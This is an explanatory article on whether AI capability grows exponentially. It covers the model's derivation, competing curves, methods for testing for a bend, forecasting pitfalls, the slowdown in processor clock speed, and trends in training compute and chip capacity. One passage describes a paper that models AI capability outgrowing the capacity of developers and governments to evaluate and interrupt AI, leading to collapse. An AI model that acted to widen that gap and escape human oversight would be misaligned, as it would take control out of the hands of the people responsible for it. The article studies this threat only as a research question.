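# The exponential model of capability growth: evidence from talent, compute and capital, and what it implies about collapse

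## The exponential model and what "capability" and "collapse" mean in it

The exponential model of capability growth is the assumption that what an actor such as a company, country or AI system can do grows by a constant percentage per unit of time. Its formula is C(t) = C0·e^(βt), where C is capability, t is time and e is approximately 2.718. Forecasters use it to project what AI systems will be able to do years from now. Writers on catastrophic risk use it to argue that growing capability will eventually overwhelm the people and institutions meant to contain it, or even a whole civilisation. The case for the model usually starts from the inputs that produce capability, which are talent, capital and compute (the chips and computing time used to build and run AI).

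### From one assumption to the curve

The model needs only one assumption, that capability grows at a speed proportional to the capability already there:

dC/dt = βC

Dividing both sides by C gives (1/C)·dC/dt = β. The left side is the derivative of ln C, the natural logarithm of capability, so d(ln C)/dt = β. Integrating gives ln C(t) = ln C0 + βt, and raising e to the power of each side gives C(t) = C0·e^(βt).

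C0 is capability at the starting date. β is the proportional growth rate of capability per unit of time, which is constant in this model. Setting C(T) equal to 2C0 gives the doubling time T. C0 cancels, leaving e^(βT) = 2, so T = ln 2/β, or about 0.693/β. Capability therefore takes the same time to double at any point on the curve.

Forecasters like to draw these curves on a logarithmic scale because ln C(t) = ln C0 + βt, so an exponential becomes a straight line with slope β. Equal steps up the page stand for equal multiplications, and a bend in the line means that the growth rate has changed.

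Suppose a quantity doubles every six months. Then T is 0.5 years and β = 0.693/0.5 = 1.386 a year. Over one year the quantity grows by a factor of e^1.386, which is 4. That is an increase of 300 percent, not the 138.6 percent that β might suggest, because β is the rate at an instant and applies to a quantity that keeps growing through the year. After five years, or ten doublings, the quantity is 1,024 times its starting size.

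### Three claims in one formula

People who invoke the formula often run together three claims:

- inputs grow exponentially;
- capability grows exponentially;
- capability grows at the same β in every domain, so that one number covers programming, biology and persuasion alike.

Any of these could hold without the others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models competing AI labs and treats inputs and capability separately. Compute doubles every six months, as in the conversion above. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so that four times the research compute only doubles the pace of research. Research capacity therefore doubles once a year instead of twice. He measures capability on a separate index that runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every domain.

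At full speed, Gan's labs take about 15 months to reach the halfway point of that index and only about 3 more to finish, because better models also make the research more productive. This growth accelerates, but it does not follow C0·e^(βt), because the index starts at zero, where an exponential would remain, and stops at 1 by construction. Gan's numbers are illustrative and not estimated from data, so they are not evidence about real labs. They do show that exponential growth in compute implies very little about capability without assumptions about returns, feedback and the index.

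O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) merge the claims in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, a paper in ecological economics. They list several doubling times under the heading of exponentially growing capabilities. Training compute for leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. The smallest model able to solve a given hard problem halves in size every three months. The difficulty of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. They infer from this last trend that AI systems become more than three times as capable each year, and over a thousand times as capable within six years.

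O'Neill and colleagues' arithmetic is right: a seven-month doubling means β = 1.19 a year, or growth by a factor of 3.3 each year. But compute is an input and shrinking model size is a gain in efficiency, so only the trend in task length concerns what AI can do. The tasks behind that trend are mostly software tasks, and O'Neill and colleagues add that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks. Given that caveat, "three times as capable" means only "able to complete test tasks three times as long".

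The assumption that every domain shares a single β matters because the sum of two exponentials with different rates is not itself an exponential. Suppose two domains start level, and one doubles every six months and the other every twelve. After five years the faster has grown 1,024-fold and the slower 32-fold. An index of overall capability that adds the two together starts with a growth rate of 1.04 a year, halfway between theirs, and reaches 1.37 after five years, even though neither domain has accelerated. A forecaster who finds one β in a combined index therefore has not shown that it describes any of the parts.

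### Capability has no natural unit

Capability is best defined as how much an actor or an AI system can do at time t on a stated scale. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the scale, because capability has no unit comparable to operations for compute or dollars for capital.

Some changes of scale don't affect the growth rate. Switching from minutes to hours divides every value by 60, which changes C0 but not β. Other changes alter the shape of the curve. If C(t) is exponential, its logarithm is a straight line and its square is an exponential with twice the growth rate. All three scales rank systems in the same order, but they give different rates of progress, and progress accelerates on every scale except the logarithmic one.

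This happens in practice with the best-known chart of AI progress. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, publishes the *time horizon* of AI systems: the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. GPT-4's time horizon is about 4 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. In the simplest version of the statistics, the log-odds that an AI succeeds at a task which takes a person t minutes are

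a − b·log2(t)

where a is the ability of that AI and b is a constant shared by all of them. At a success rate of 50 percent the log-odds are zero, so the time horizon h satisfies log2(h) = a/b, or h = 2^(a/b). If a rises by the same amount every year, h grows exponentially. Both numbers come out of the same fit to the same test results, and the results cannot settle which of them is "capability".

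The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks using related statistics, resembles *a*. It has no external unit such as minutes, and its chart over time is close to a straight line, while METR's curves upwards. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the two charts are essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis, and that neither axis measures capability itself. He gives the example of two versions of Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Version 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and version 4.6 had one of 719. If time horizon measured capability, that single update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers up to version 4.5.

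That conclusion does sound absurd, but its absurdity is weaker evidence than it seems. On any exponential, each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. This is also true of compute, where nobody objects because operations can be counted. Minutes may well be the right unit for measuring how long a job an AI can do without help, and in that sense the large jump is real. Lewis's example is evidence against using minutes to measure ability in general.

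Even on METR's chart, multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always be equally difficult. When Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty vary more flexibly with task length, they found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They do not dispute that time horizons have risen exponentially, and their method doesn't use release dates, so the trend over time cannot be a product of the fit. Evidence can therefore support or refute the claim that time horizons on these tasks have grown exponentially, but the same claim about capability has no content until somebody chooses a measure.

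Pretraining loss follows yet another shape, a straight line with a sharp bend. It measures how badly a language model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to figures that OpenAI had published for its own models, measured as log-perplexity on a fixed set of material from the company's codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, when models learn to solve science problems and write code. A lab could make large gains at that stage without changing the loss curve.

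### Two meanings of collapse

Collapse is the failure of a protected system, which may be the human review of an AI's work, a government or a civilisation. Writers differ on whether recovery follows. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines irreversible civilisational collapse as the permanent loss of the capacity to preserve or restore a viable human future. In other models, a society collapses, lies dormant for some decades and restarts with part of its technology intact.

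Modellers represent collapse in two ways. One is as a limit being crossed, so that the system fails once a load exceeds what it can bear or a stock runs out. The other is as a random event with a *hazard rate*, the probability of collapse per unit of time given that it has not happened yet.

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, include both resource depletion and random hazard in one simulation of ten possible futures, each lasting a thousand years. In the future they call "Living with the Land", society starts with 600 units of resources, uses 2.5 a year and faces no random hazard. At those baseline values, the stock runs out after 240 years. In "Sword of Damocles", the stock would last 1,600 years, longer than the simulation, but every year carries a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe. The date of collapse therefore can't be calculated, but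 the probability of getting through the first century is about 61 percent. The probability of catastrophe over a period is less than the sum of the monthly hazards, because each month's risk applies only if the earlier months went well. In Gan's example, a 1 percent monthly hazard makes a catastrophe about 11 percent likely over a year, rather than 12 percent.

Neither definition requires exponential growth. In the simulation by Blanco and colleagues, technological capacity rises by a fixed amount each year and affects neither resource use nor the hazard. Anyone who argues that growing AI capability leads to collapse has to show that capability adds to the load on some limit or raises the hazard.

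Sienicki and Sienicki subtract control capacity, meaning the ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate and interrupt what AI does, from the AI's capability. They imagine a critical gap beyond which control is inadequate, but they don't quantify it because neither quantity has an agreed scale and the subtraction requires a common one. They also observe that a widening gap may remain safe for some time, while a constant gap may already be unsafe.

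*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) offers a simple case of the hazard version. It assumes that the number of entities able to destroy a civilisation grows exponentially and that each has the same small chance of doing so in any year, so the risk grows with their number. Because the model counts entities, it avoids the problem of units, though the paper restricts it to time spans short enough that the number does not become extremely large.

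The choice of scale matters when collapse is modelled with a hazard rate, but not when it is modelled as capability passing a limit. If capability passes a limit on a certain date, its logarithm passes the logarithm of the limit on the same date, so changing the scale does not change the date. With a hazard rate, the claim that risk is proportional to capability has a different meaning on each scale. Risk doubles with every doubling of the time horizon if capability is measured in minutes, but rises by a fixed amount each time if capability is the logarithm of those minutes.

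### Why modellers choose the form

The exponential is attractive partly because it has only two parameters, C0 and β, and two good measurements are enough to fix both. Two measurements are also enough to fix a straight line, so a perfect fit to two points is no evidence for either shape. The exponential also gives closed-form answers, which are formulas that anyone can evaluate without a simulation. Research capacity grows exponentially in Gan's model, for example, so he can write a formula for when a lab reaches the top of his index. Halving the share of compute that goes into research, from 50 to 25 percent, moves that date only from 18 months to 22.1, because the slower lab does its later research with more compute.

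The exponential model's other attraction is that it has precedents older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 based a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general on the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later extended the law to human thought, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, a date that has now passed. Adams inferred growth in capability from growth in an input, and generalized from one domain to all of them.

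Later writers had a better template in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil generalised from it, but added a qualification that Adams had not. Kurzweil argued that any single technology grows exponentially for a while and then levels off in an S-curve, while growth across the whole succession of technologies stays exponential because each takes over from the one before. On that view, β stays steady only if the next technology arrives in time.

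## How to tell exponential growth from other curves

Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Other curves bend on that scale if their growth rate falls or rises, and have a corner if it jumps. Telling them apart requires estimating how the growth rate changes over time. This is hard because several of these curves look almost exactly like an exponential for years.

### The rival curves

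In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) starts from the equation dC/dt = k·C^r, which produces four of the curves. The exponent r sets how strongly existing capability, C, speeds up further growth. Growth is linear if r is 0, a power law if r is between 0 and 1, exponential if r is 1, and hyperbolic if r is above 1. The other three curves need different equations.

| Curve | dC/dt | C(t) | Growth rate | On a log scale |
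|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | βC | C0·e^(βt) | constant (0) | straight line |
| Linear | a | C0 + at | falls (−) | flattens, but has no ceiling |
| Power law | k·C^r, 0 < r < 1 | approaches A·t^p, with p = 1/(1 − r) | falls (−) | flattens, but has no ceiling |
| Logistic | kC(1 − C/L) | L/(1 + (L/C0 − 1)·e^(−kt)) | falls to zero (−) | nearly straight, then levels off at L |
| Hyperbolic (r = 2) | kC² | C0/(1 − kC0·t) | rises (+) | steepens, infinite at t = 1/(kC0) |
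| Doubly exponential | k·C·ln C, C > 1 | C0^(e^(kt)) | rises (+) | steepens, always finite |
| Piecewise exponential | β1·C until date T, then β2·C | C0·e^(β1·t), then C(T)·e^(β2·(t − T)) | jumps once, up or down | two straight lines meeting at a corner |

The other curves differ in how their doubling times change. In linear growth each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and in quadratic growth (C proportional to t²) about 1.4 times as long. On the hyperbolic curve in the table each doubling takes half as long as the last, so a quantity that first doubled in six months would become infinite after one year. Nobody expects a real quantity to do that, so people who use hyperbolic models expect them to fit only for a while.

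Doubly exponential growth also accelerates, but it never reaches infinity. If the logarithm of C doubles every six months, C goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 within two years. Ord distinguishes this from growth that reaches infinity at a fixed date by adding up the time needed to pass through every level of C, which is the integral of 1/f(C) when dC/dt = f(C). The total is finite when f(C) is kC², but has no limit when f(C) is k·C·ln C, which produces doubly exponential growth. A rising growth rate is therefore poor evidence that a curve is heading for infinity at a fixed date. Capability that grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third would roughly follow e^(0.05t²), which eventually overtakes every exponential but never becomes infinite.

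Piecewise growth is easy to confuse with smooth acceleration. *What Next?*, a paper on research goals for computing, divides the history of computing power per dollar into three exponentials, with a doubling every seven years before transistors (β = 0.10 a year), every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985 (β = 0.30), and every year after that (β = 0.69). A single accelerating curve might fit the same century about as well, but it implies that β will go on rising, while the piecewise version implies that β will stay at 0.69 until something changes it. Growth can also slow at a break. *Green HPC* (2024) found a break in the performance of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in the second half of 2013, after which growth slowed to roughly the pace of Moore's law.

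### Testing for a bend

A test for exponential growth takes six steps.

1. Take the natural logarithm of every value.
2. Fit a straight line, ln C = a + βt, whose slope estimates β.
3. Examine the residuals, which are the gaps between the points and the line. If growth is exponential they should scatter without a pattern. Points that lie below the line at both ends and above it in the middle suggest that growth is slowing, and the reverse suggests acceleration. If the residuals form a sharp peak or trough, the slope may have changed once.
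4. Fit ln C = a + bt + ct². The growth rate is now b + 2ct, so c measures the curvature: negative if growth is slowing, positive if it is accelerating, zero if it is exponential. Calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for c as well as the estimate.
5. Compare the candidate curves by out-of-sample error. Fit each of them to the earlier data only, forecast the later data, and measure all the misses on the same scale.
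6. Remove the newest point and refit, then remove the next newest. If c changes sign or the doubling time moves a lot, the result depends on one or two observations.

If the interval for c includes zero, the data are compatible with exponential growth, but also with every other value of c in the interval. A negative c doesn't identify the curve either, because logistic, linear and power-law growth all produce one. Step 5 is needed because an extra parameter never worsens the fit to the data used to estimate it, so the more flexible curve has an advantage until the curves are compared on their predictions.

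In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested cost forecasts out of sample for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. Starting from past dates, they estimated each trend from six consecutive annual costs and forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. A random walk with drift did better on average than a fitted line, especially over short periods. In a random walk, the gain from an unusually good year is permanent and the forecast starts from the latest value, whereas with a fitted line the gain is a deviation that soon disappears. They found clear breaks in some of the trends, but not enough of them, or large enough ones, to make forecasting useless.

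Their formula shows how fast the uncertainty grows. If K is the typical size of a year's random shock to the logarithm of cost, a forecast τ years ahead based on m yearly changes has an average squared error of

K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from error in the estimated slope. For solar modules, K is about 0.15, and costs fell by about 10 percent a year. A ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes has a typical error of 5.5K, or 0.82, which is a factor of 2.3. The predicted fall in cost is only a factor of 2.7. Two-thirds of the squared error comes from the slope, so a longer record would reduce the error considerably.

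### An exponential and a logistic curve side by side

Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every six months forever. Another also starts at 1 and initially grows at the same rate, but follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000. The table compares them after three, four and five years. The last column shows the curvature that applying step 4 to the logistic would give on average, with readings every six months and an independent random error of about 10 percent in each.

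| Years of data | Exponential | Logistic | Shortfall | Curvature c of the logistic (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 60 | 6% | −0.011 (−0.10 to +0.07) |
| 4 | 256 | 205 | 20% | −0.025 (−0.07 to +0.02) |
| 5 | 1,024 | 508 | 50% | −0.052 (−0.08 to −0.03) |

After three years the gap is smaller than the error in a single reading. After four years it is 20 percent, and the interval for c still includes zero. The test detects the slowdown only at five years, when the exponential forecast is already twice the true value.

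Even with perfect measurements, a forecaster who fits only a straight line can be badly wrong. Fitted to the logarithms of seven error-free readings from the logistic's first three years, the line gives a doubling time of 6.1 months and comes within 2 percent of every reading. It accounts for over 99.9 percent of the variation in the logarithms. But it forecasts about 950 for the end of year five, when the true value is 508.

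Early data contain plenty of information about k but very little about the ceiling L, because L appears only in the factor 1 − C/L, which starts at 0.999 and is still 0.94 after three years. With a ceiling of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the curve would stand at 64 after three years instead of 60. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that the ceiling can be even harder to estimate for other S-curves. If the ceiling doesn't slow growth at all until C reaches half of it, even an infinite number of perfect readings below that point contain no information about where the ceiling is. Something like this can happen when a new product spreads first among enthusiasts and later among people who behave differently.

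An S-curve fitted to early data still produces a ceiling, but usually one that is too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, reports that fitted logistic curves flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. Sandberg and colleagues found that such fits tend to put the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. One of their examples is a July 2020 forecast that COVID-19 would infect 14.12 million people in total. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times that many cases. Forecasters have also been predicting an imminent peak in world oil production since the 1950s, but production kept rising. Fisher and Severini describe a milder failure by Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, whose S-curve for internet use levelled off at around 72 percent. In the United States the figure is now about 92 percent.

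These cases show that it is unwise to predict a plateau from a fitted S-curve alone, but they don't show that growth is exponential. The same lack of information affects both curves, so the forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from other evidence, such as the size of a population or the physics of a device. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the turning point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that resistance to growth builds up early.

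Several S-curves together can also look like an exponential, as in Kurzweil's argument about successive technologies. *Big and Small* (2010) describes how the energy of particle accelerators rose by a factor of 10 billion in 60 years, doubling about every 1.8 years, although each type of accelerator levelled off and had to be replaced by a new one. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) propose a different mechanism, in which separate advances, such as larger base models and training in reasoning, each follow an S-curve and multiply each other's effects. They describe the product as growing exponentially until the last advance levels off. But in their approximation, which spaces the turning points of the S-curves evenly, the growth rate falls steadily to zero over that period. With enough data, a curvature test could detect that decline, but it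 would show no lasting bend in a trend like that of the accelerators, where new technologies kept arriving.

### Traps in fitting trends

Short records are the most common problem. Many of the series that Farmer and Lafond used had only 15 or 20 annual values, too few to show which kind of curve a single series followed, so they tested their method on the pooled data from all the technologies. AI trends based on a handful of leading models also have too few data points, and there are not 52 comparable trends to pool them with.

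The choice of data points matters as much as their number. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) measures long-term improvement from record-breaking results only. This makes sense for studying the frontier, but a series of records cannot go down. Two years without a record leave a gap in the chart instead of low points, so a fitted line may barely reflect the stall. Results that were partly lucky are also more likely to count as records. Choosing which technologies to study after the outcome is known has a similar effect. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which ones to drop. Farmer and Lafond report that their main results change little when they vary the data they include, which is somewhat reassuring.

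What a data series measures can change over time. A television set sold in 2000 is a different product from one sold in 1950, so the trend in television prices understates the improvement. Testers replace benchmark tasks that have become too easy, and then have to put old and new scores on one scale. An error in that conversion produces a jump in the scores, which can appear as a change in β when a curve is fitted to them.

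Errors can also be correlated. The confidence interval in step 4 assumes they are independent, but successive AI models from one company share code, data and staff, so if one is above the trend, the next probably is too. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, 15 points estimate an average only about as precisely as five independent ones. Intervals that ignore this are too narrow, and random drift can look like a real bend. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* warns that short stretches of noisy exponential growth can look like S-curves that disappear in longer records.

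Which curve fits best can depend on the scale on which a forecaster measures errors. Squaring errors in C itself gives a 10 percent miss at C = 1,000 ten thousand times the weight of a 10 percent miss at C = 10, so the newest points dominate the fit. Squaring errors in ln C weights both misses equally. In the dispute over AI time horizons, Ge and colleagues compared a sigmoid they had fitted on the raw scale with an exponential METR had fitted on the log scale. Measured on the raw scale, the sigmoid's mean squared error was 27 and the exponential's was 340. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair.

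Out-of-sample tests don't always identify the better model either. Wright's law, the main alternative to Moore's law for forecasting costs, predicts that cost falls as a power of the total number of units made. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods' errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size. If production grows exponentially, Wright's law also implies that cost falls exponentially over time, so cost data alone cannot distinguish the two laws.

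Even a very good fit is weak evidence about the future. O'Neill and colleagues extend their seven-month doubling to 2030 and arrive at AI roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4. That is 12.3 doublings, or 86 months of growth. Over the same period, a doubling time of eight months would give a factor of 1,700, and one of six months would give 21,000. All three figures assume that growth stays exponential. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is more careful. It projects a time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks, and warns that the method ignores what drives the trend, which may already have changed. An interval like this covers uncertainty about the fitted trend but not the chance that growth will stop following it.

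### Processor clock speed: a long exponential that slowed

Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes each second. *CPU DB*, a database of processor history, records that Intel's first microprocessor ran at up to 740 kilohertz in November 1971. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade At The Ceiling* reports that Intel introduced a 3.8-gigahertz Pentium 4 in November 2004. That is a 5,100-fold increase in 33 years, or a doubling every 2.7 years on average.

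Then growth almost stopped. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) put the increase at about 100-fold a decade before 2004, or a doubling every 18 months, and about 2-fold a decade afterwards. In the table of curves, this is a piecewise exponential whose β dropped from 0.46 to 0.07. By 2010 clock speeds were about a tenth of what the old trend would have produced. In 2002 people had predicted 30-gigahertz processors by 2010.

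A curvature test would probably not have helped them predict the slowdown. Single-processor performance on standard benchmarks had grown by more than 50 percent a year for 16 years, and its logarithmic plot was close to a straight line until about 2004. The warning sign was chips' power consumption, which had also been growing exponentially and was approaching a known limit. A chip's power consumption is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. For years engineers had offset higher speeds by shrinking the transistors and lowering the voltage. But lower voltages require transistors that switch on more easily, and these leak current even when they are off. The National Research Council explains that each 0.1-volt reduction in the switching threshold increases the leakage about tenfold, so engineers had to stop lowering the threshold. Air cooling can handle about 130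 watts per chip, and the 3.8-gigahertz Pentium 4 was rated at 115 watts.

Designers had also raised clock speeds in a less visible way, by doing less work in each cycle. They cut the cycle's length from 60–90 basic gate delays in the late 1980s to 12–25 by 2004. This made clocks roughly four times faster, on top of the gain from faster transistors, but left little more to cut. Anyone who had separated the trend into its causes could have seen that this one was running out.

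How abrupt the slowdown looks depends on the measure. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) compares mainstream processors by their benchmark scores, using a trend line drawn by eye. Performance rose 28-fold between 1996 and 2004 and 4.6-fold over the next eight years, so annual growth fell from about 52 percent to 21 percent. Growth in clock speed fell much more than this, but processors were still getting more done in each cycle. Meanwhile the number of transistors per chip kept growing exponentially, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip.

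## Compute: chips, training runs and algorithmic efficiency

The data on compute are better than the data on talent or capital, and forecasters who expect capability to grow exponentially usually start with compute. Like clock speed, compute has had several sources of growth at once, and some are closer to running out than others. The term "compute" also covers four different quantities that grow at different rates.

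### Four quantities with one name

- Training compute is the number of operations (single additions or multiplications, often called FLOPs) in one training run. The largest known runs use more than 10^26.
- Installed capacity is the combined speed of all the AI chips in the world. Analysts count it in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip.
- AI companies also spend compute on running models for their users, known as inference, and on research experiments.
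- Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 5× | 5.2 months | since 2020 | 4× to 6× (90% interval), with little data on closed models after early 2025 |
| Installed capacity, worldwide | 3× | 7.6 months | 2025 | 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of the year |
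| Research and inference at one company, OpenAI | 4× | 6 months | 2023 to 2025 | 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90% interval) |
| Effective compute of the largest runs | 6× to 30× | 2.4 to 4.6 months | recent years | a calculation, not a measurement |

The rate for training runs comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on November 5, 2026, and the interval around it is also Epoch AI's. The row on installed capacity comes from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and the row on OpenAI from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), both by Epoch AI. Nobody measures effective compute directly. The range in the table is an estimated sixfold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute that either stays flat or grows fivefold.

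Current sales figures imply that installed computing capacity will grow somewhat more slowly, even if chip sales keep growing at the same rate. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips following the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The installed stock grew faster than sales in 2025 because it was still small compared with one year's sales. For example, if the stock rose from 1 unit to 3 that year, companies added 2 units. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, they would add 5 units the next year, for a total of 8, and 12.5 the year after, for a total of 20.5. The stock would grow 2.7-fold and then 2.6-fold, with the rate gradually approaching 2.5-fold.

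OpenAI is the only leading AI company that has disclosed its computing capacity over several years, which it reported as electrical power. From this, Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Research used more than half of OpenAI's compute in 2024. In 2025 research and inference each used about half, so inference must have grown faster than the total, and research more slowly. Most of the research compute in 2024 went to experiments, and only a minority to the final training runs for released models.

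Figures for the other companies are much rougher. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the end of 2025 is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind and 0.84 to 1.72 million for Anthropic. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log every job on their chips and, after an independent audit, publish the totals for customers, research and idle time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things that AI companies should disclose.

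### Whether training runs kept growing fivefold

The fivefold rate is an average since 2020, a period in which the compute of the top models grew about 10,000-fold. O'Neill and colleagues give almost the same rate for 2010 to 2024, with compute doubling every five to six months. Neither figure is good evidence about the last two years, because AI companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret for competitive reasons. Epoch AI acknowledges it has limited data on closed models after early 2025.

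The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, which took about 5×10^26 operations. xAI released the model in July 2025. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 5×10^27 by December 2026. Public estimates are well below that. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), a report on remarks by a former White House adviser, gives roughly 10^27 for leading models. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database, shows the record still growing exponentially up to August 2026, but its recent points are uncertain, and a chart of records would not fall even if newer runs were smaller.

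On December 4, 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably fewer. Even 10^27 was therefore far too high for most of its models. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, a second training stage that uses a lot of compute.

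In a comment on that thread, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" allows for larger runs for Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, and his calculations use 3×10^26 operations for the first version of Fable 5. If that is about right, Anthropic's largest runs may have kept growing quickly while its typical run did not. In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a writer who had heard from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger, yet almost two years later most of them were still below 10^26 operations.

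A shortage of chips can't explain this. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. With that many, a run of 10^26 operations would take about two and a half days, and a full year would be enough for 150 such runs. Most of the chips serve customers or run experiments, and they are spread over several sites, but the total capacity is still far more than one such run needs.

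Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons why companies held back from very large runs. Such a run would have needed data centers in several locations to work together, and training an existing model to reason gave comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining a bigger one. The second reason depends on the relative returns to the two methods, which can change again. Fivefold growth is well established for 2020 to early 2025, but the evidence since then suggests that it slowed, at least among publicly known runs.

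### Longer runs, better chips and more chips

Training compute can grow because a run lasts longer, each chip does more, or a company uses more chips. Epoch AI reports that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Epoch AI also estimates that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval from 1.3 to 1.5. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 gives 2.5-fold annual growth in the value of the chips in use on any one day.

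Because these factors multiply, their logarithms give each one's share of the growth. Longer runs account for about 20 percent, better chips for 24 percent and more chips for 56 percent. This split is rough because the figures cover different periods. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs.

Longer runs will stop helping soonest. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach about nine months around 2027 (90 percent interval 2025 to 2029), and considers anything longer uneconomic. A run that starts earlier has more time but has to make do with older chips and methods. Suppose that what a developer can achieve per day of training improves at rate g, and that each run keeps the chips and methods it started with. A run of length L that must finish on a fixed date then achieves an amount proportional to

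L·e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Nine months corresponds to g = 1.33 a year, or a 3.8-fold annual improvement. If algorithms alone improved sixfold a year, the best length would be under seven months.

Once run length stops growing, fivefold growth drops to about 3.6-fold unless companies add chips faster. The limit is less strict than the formula implies, because a developer can continue pretraining an old model with new methods. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both do this.

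Chips can keep improving for some years, though unevenly. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation came to account for most new spending. An estimate of β from either period alone would have been badly misleading.

The number of chips has grown mostly because companies spent more on them, but the leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of all operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies start with a 20 percent share and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, they hold 40 percent after two and a half years and over 80 percent after five. Their share cannot exceed 100 percent, so around then their compute can grow no faster than the world's. Epoch AI calculates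 that sustaining fourfold annual growth after that point would require spending on chips and data centers to more than double every year.

### What algorithmic efficiency measures

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* defines algorithmic progress broadly, as anything in the algorithms, data or training techniques that lets a model reach the same capability with less computation. Measuring it requires a scale of capability that works across several years. Most benchmarks are too short-lived, because a 2022 model scores close to zero on 2026 tests and a 2026 model gets almost everything right on 2022 tests.

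Ho and colleagues solve this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by combining many benchmarks. The index based on their work, described in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, uses item response theory, which places test-takers and test questions on a single scale. Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same tests, as long as enough other models link those tests.

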